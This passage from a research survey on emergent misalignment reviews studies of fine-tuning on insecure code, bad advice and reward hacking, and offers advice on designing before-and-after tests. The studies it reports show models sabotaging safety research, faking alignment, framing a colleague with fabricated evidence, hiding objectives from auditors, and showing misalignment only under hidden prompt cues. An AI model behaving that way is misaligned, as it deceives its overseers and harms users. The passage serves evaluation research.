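| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B base model | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Other training data has stronger effects. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned by the same measure, though many of the measure's questions concern people's safety and so overlap with the training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside the training subject, respectively. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models that found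 much lower rates, well under 1%.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model takes on a harmful character it learned during its original training. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the problem to training for too long. They recommend stopping at the last checkpoint before the gap becomes statistically significant, because models in their code experiments had already learned an average of 93% of the task by then. But a gap may still exist when it isn't statistically significant. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

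Some of the effect may come from accidental properties of the data. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could cure a misaligned model almost immediately. But the cure depended largely on the length of the responses, and it was no longer immediate once the researchers evened out the lengths. Some questions are also predictably more susceptible than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict alignment scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning began.

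A single rate can also combine different problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces models that directly recommend harmful things. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control and reports capability, coherence and refusals separately, which should prevent a confused model from being mistaken for a malicious one.

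### Learning to cheat on tests

Insecure code is an artificial training set, but bad examples also arise in ordinary training when a model finds a loophole in a learned or written reward and practises exploiting it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

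Outsiders had no access to that model or its environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Their controls went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. In the most misaligned of these runs, the average misalignment rate over six evaluations was between 4.0% and 6.4%.

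Most of the increase came from one or two evaluations. In one, the model works as a trading assistant that will gain influence if a human colleague gets caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate evidence against the colleague. After training on documents about cheating, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of attempts with one random seed and 39% with another. The control also became more misaligned, which made the comparison less clear.

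*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The study used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and models that learned to cheat ended up doing so nearly every time. Those models scored higher for misalignment than models trained with the loopholes closed. With inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable, models cheated just as much, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from this technique in their models.

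Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model with 56,000 synthetic documents that present cheating as a helpful way to find bugs. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. A tester who had only asked the model about its attitudes would have expected the documents to lower the scores.

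They suspect that the original training data already links cheating with bad character, and that the documents strengthened this link instead of breaking it. Documents could also create a new link. A model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers if it had first been trained on documents saying that models that cheat prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Learning to cheat without those documents didn't have this effect. The evidence comes from one model and one environment, so it isn't conclusive.

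Models can also be exposed to cheating by accident. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples showed cheating, and that later reinforcement learning spread the behavior beyond the original subject.

### From some biases to others, and from rules to traits

Broad effects may not look malicious. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about a set of biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit only some of them. The model also exploited biases held out of that training. In an open-source replication from December 2025, Anthropic interprets this as evidence that the model had adopted the objective behind the examples. The model didn't have to discover the held-out biases, because the documents described them, but a test limited to the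 biases in the training examples would still have missed some of the new behaviour. Attempts to expose the replicated model through conversation alone also failed.

The same worry applies to written rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) considers a rule that the model should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. A model trained on this rule might learn more broadly that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. *Claude’s new constitution* gives this kind of generalisation as a reason to explain the purpose of a behaviour instead of only prescribing it, though it grants that firm rules can make a model more predictable.

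This is a hypothesis about that rule, not a measured result. Results from inoculation prompting give it some support, because the same cheating had different broader effects depending on the stated reason for it. The politeness specification could have a similar problem. If training rewards an apology even when the customer is wrong, the model might learn to apologise more often, or it might learn to give in. Only a test outside customer service would distinguish the two.

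### A before-and-after test

These experiments suggest that the tester should fix a set of tasks and the scoring rules before seeing any answers. The drop from 20% to 6% in the original study shows how much the result depends on who chose the questions and when. For the politeness model, the tasks could cover factual accuracy, medical and legal advice, coding, refusals, and agreement with users who are wrong.

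Next, the tester needs a comparison model that starts from the same weights and gets the same prompts and number of steps, but with a reward that leaves out the specification under test. The original model isn't enough for this comparison because any further training can change behaviour, as it did in Golechha and colleagues' controls. Suppose harmful answers make up 1% of the original model's output, 4% after training for politeness, and 3% after the comparison training. The comparison training added two points without the politeness specification, so only one of the three points added by the politeness training is evidence against that specification.

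Both kinds of training have to be run several times with different random seeds, because a thousand answers from one trained model give a precise estimate for that model but don't show what the next training run would produce. Jose and Stastny therefore treat each run as a single observation. They calculate how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs of each kind, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so the result can't reach the usual 5% level even if the two kinds of run separate perfectly. With four runs of each kind, the lowest possible value is 0.029.

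That is expensive for a large model, and testing a smaller one instead may miss a problem that the large one has. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, the effect was consistent across seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

### What finding nothing rules out

If none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of misaligned answers is about 0.4%. The limit is much weaker for training runs, because far fewer are usually tested. If five runs all produce well-behaved models, up to 45% of future runs could still produce misaligned ones, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Twenty such runs lower the limit to 14%, and 59 lower it to 5%.

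Both limits also assume that future prompts resemble the battery. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that this assumption can fail badly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, each answered 100 times. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

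Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0% for that model and was 22.3% for one trained on only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove the effect. After training with an inoculation prompt, prompts of a similar form also sometimes bring the misalignment back, even when they mean the opposite.

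The battery should therefore include versions of its unrelated questions that look like the training data. For the politeness model, a tester could write a medical question as a customer complaint, with an order number and a greeting, and compare the model's answer with its answer to the plain version. This covers only the cues the tester thinks of. Dubiński and colleagues knew to try fishing trips because they had written the recipes, but a tester who hasn't seen the training data would have to guess.
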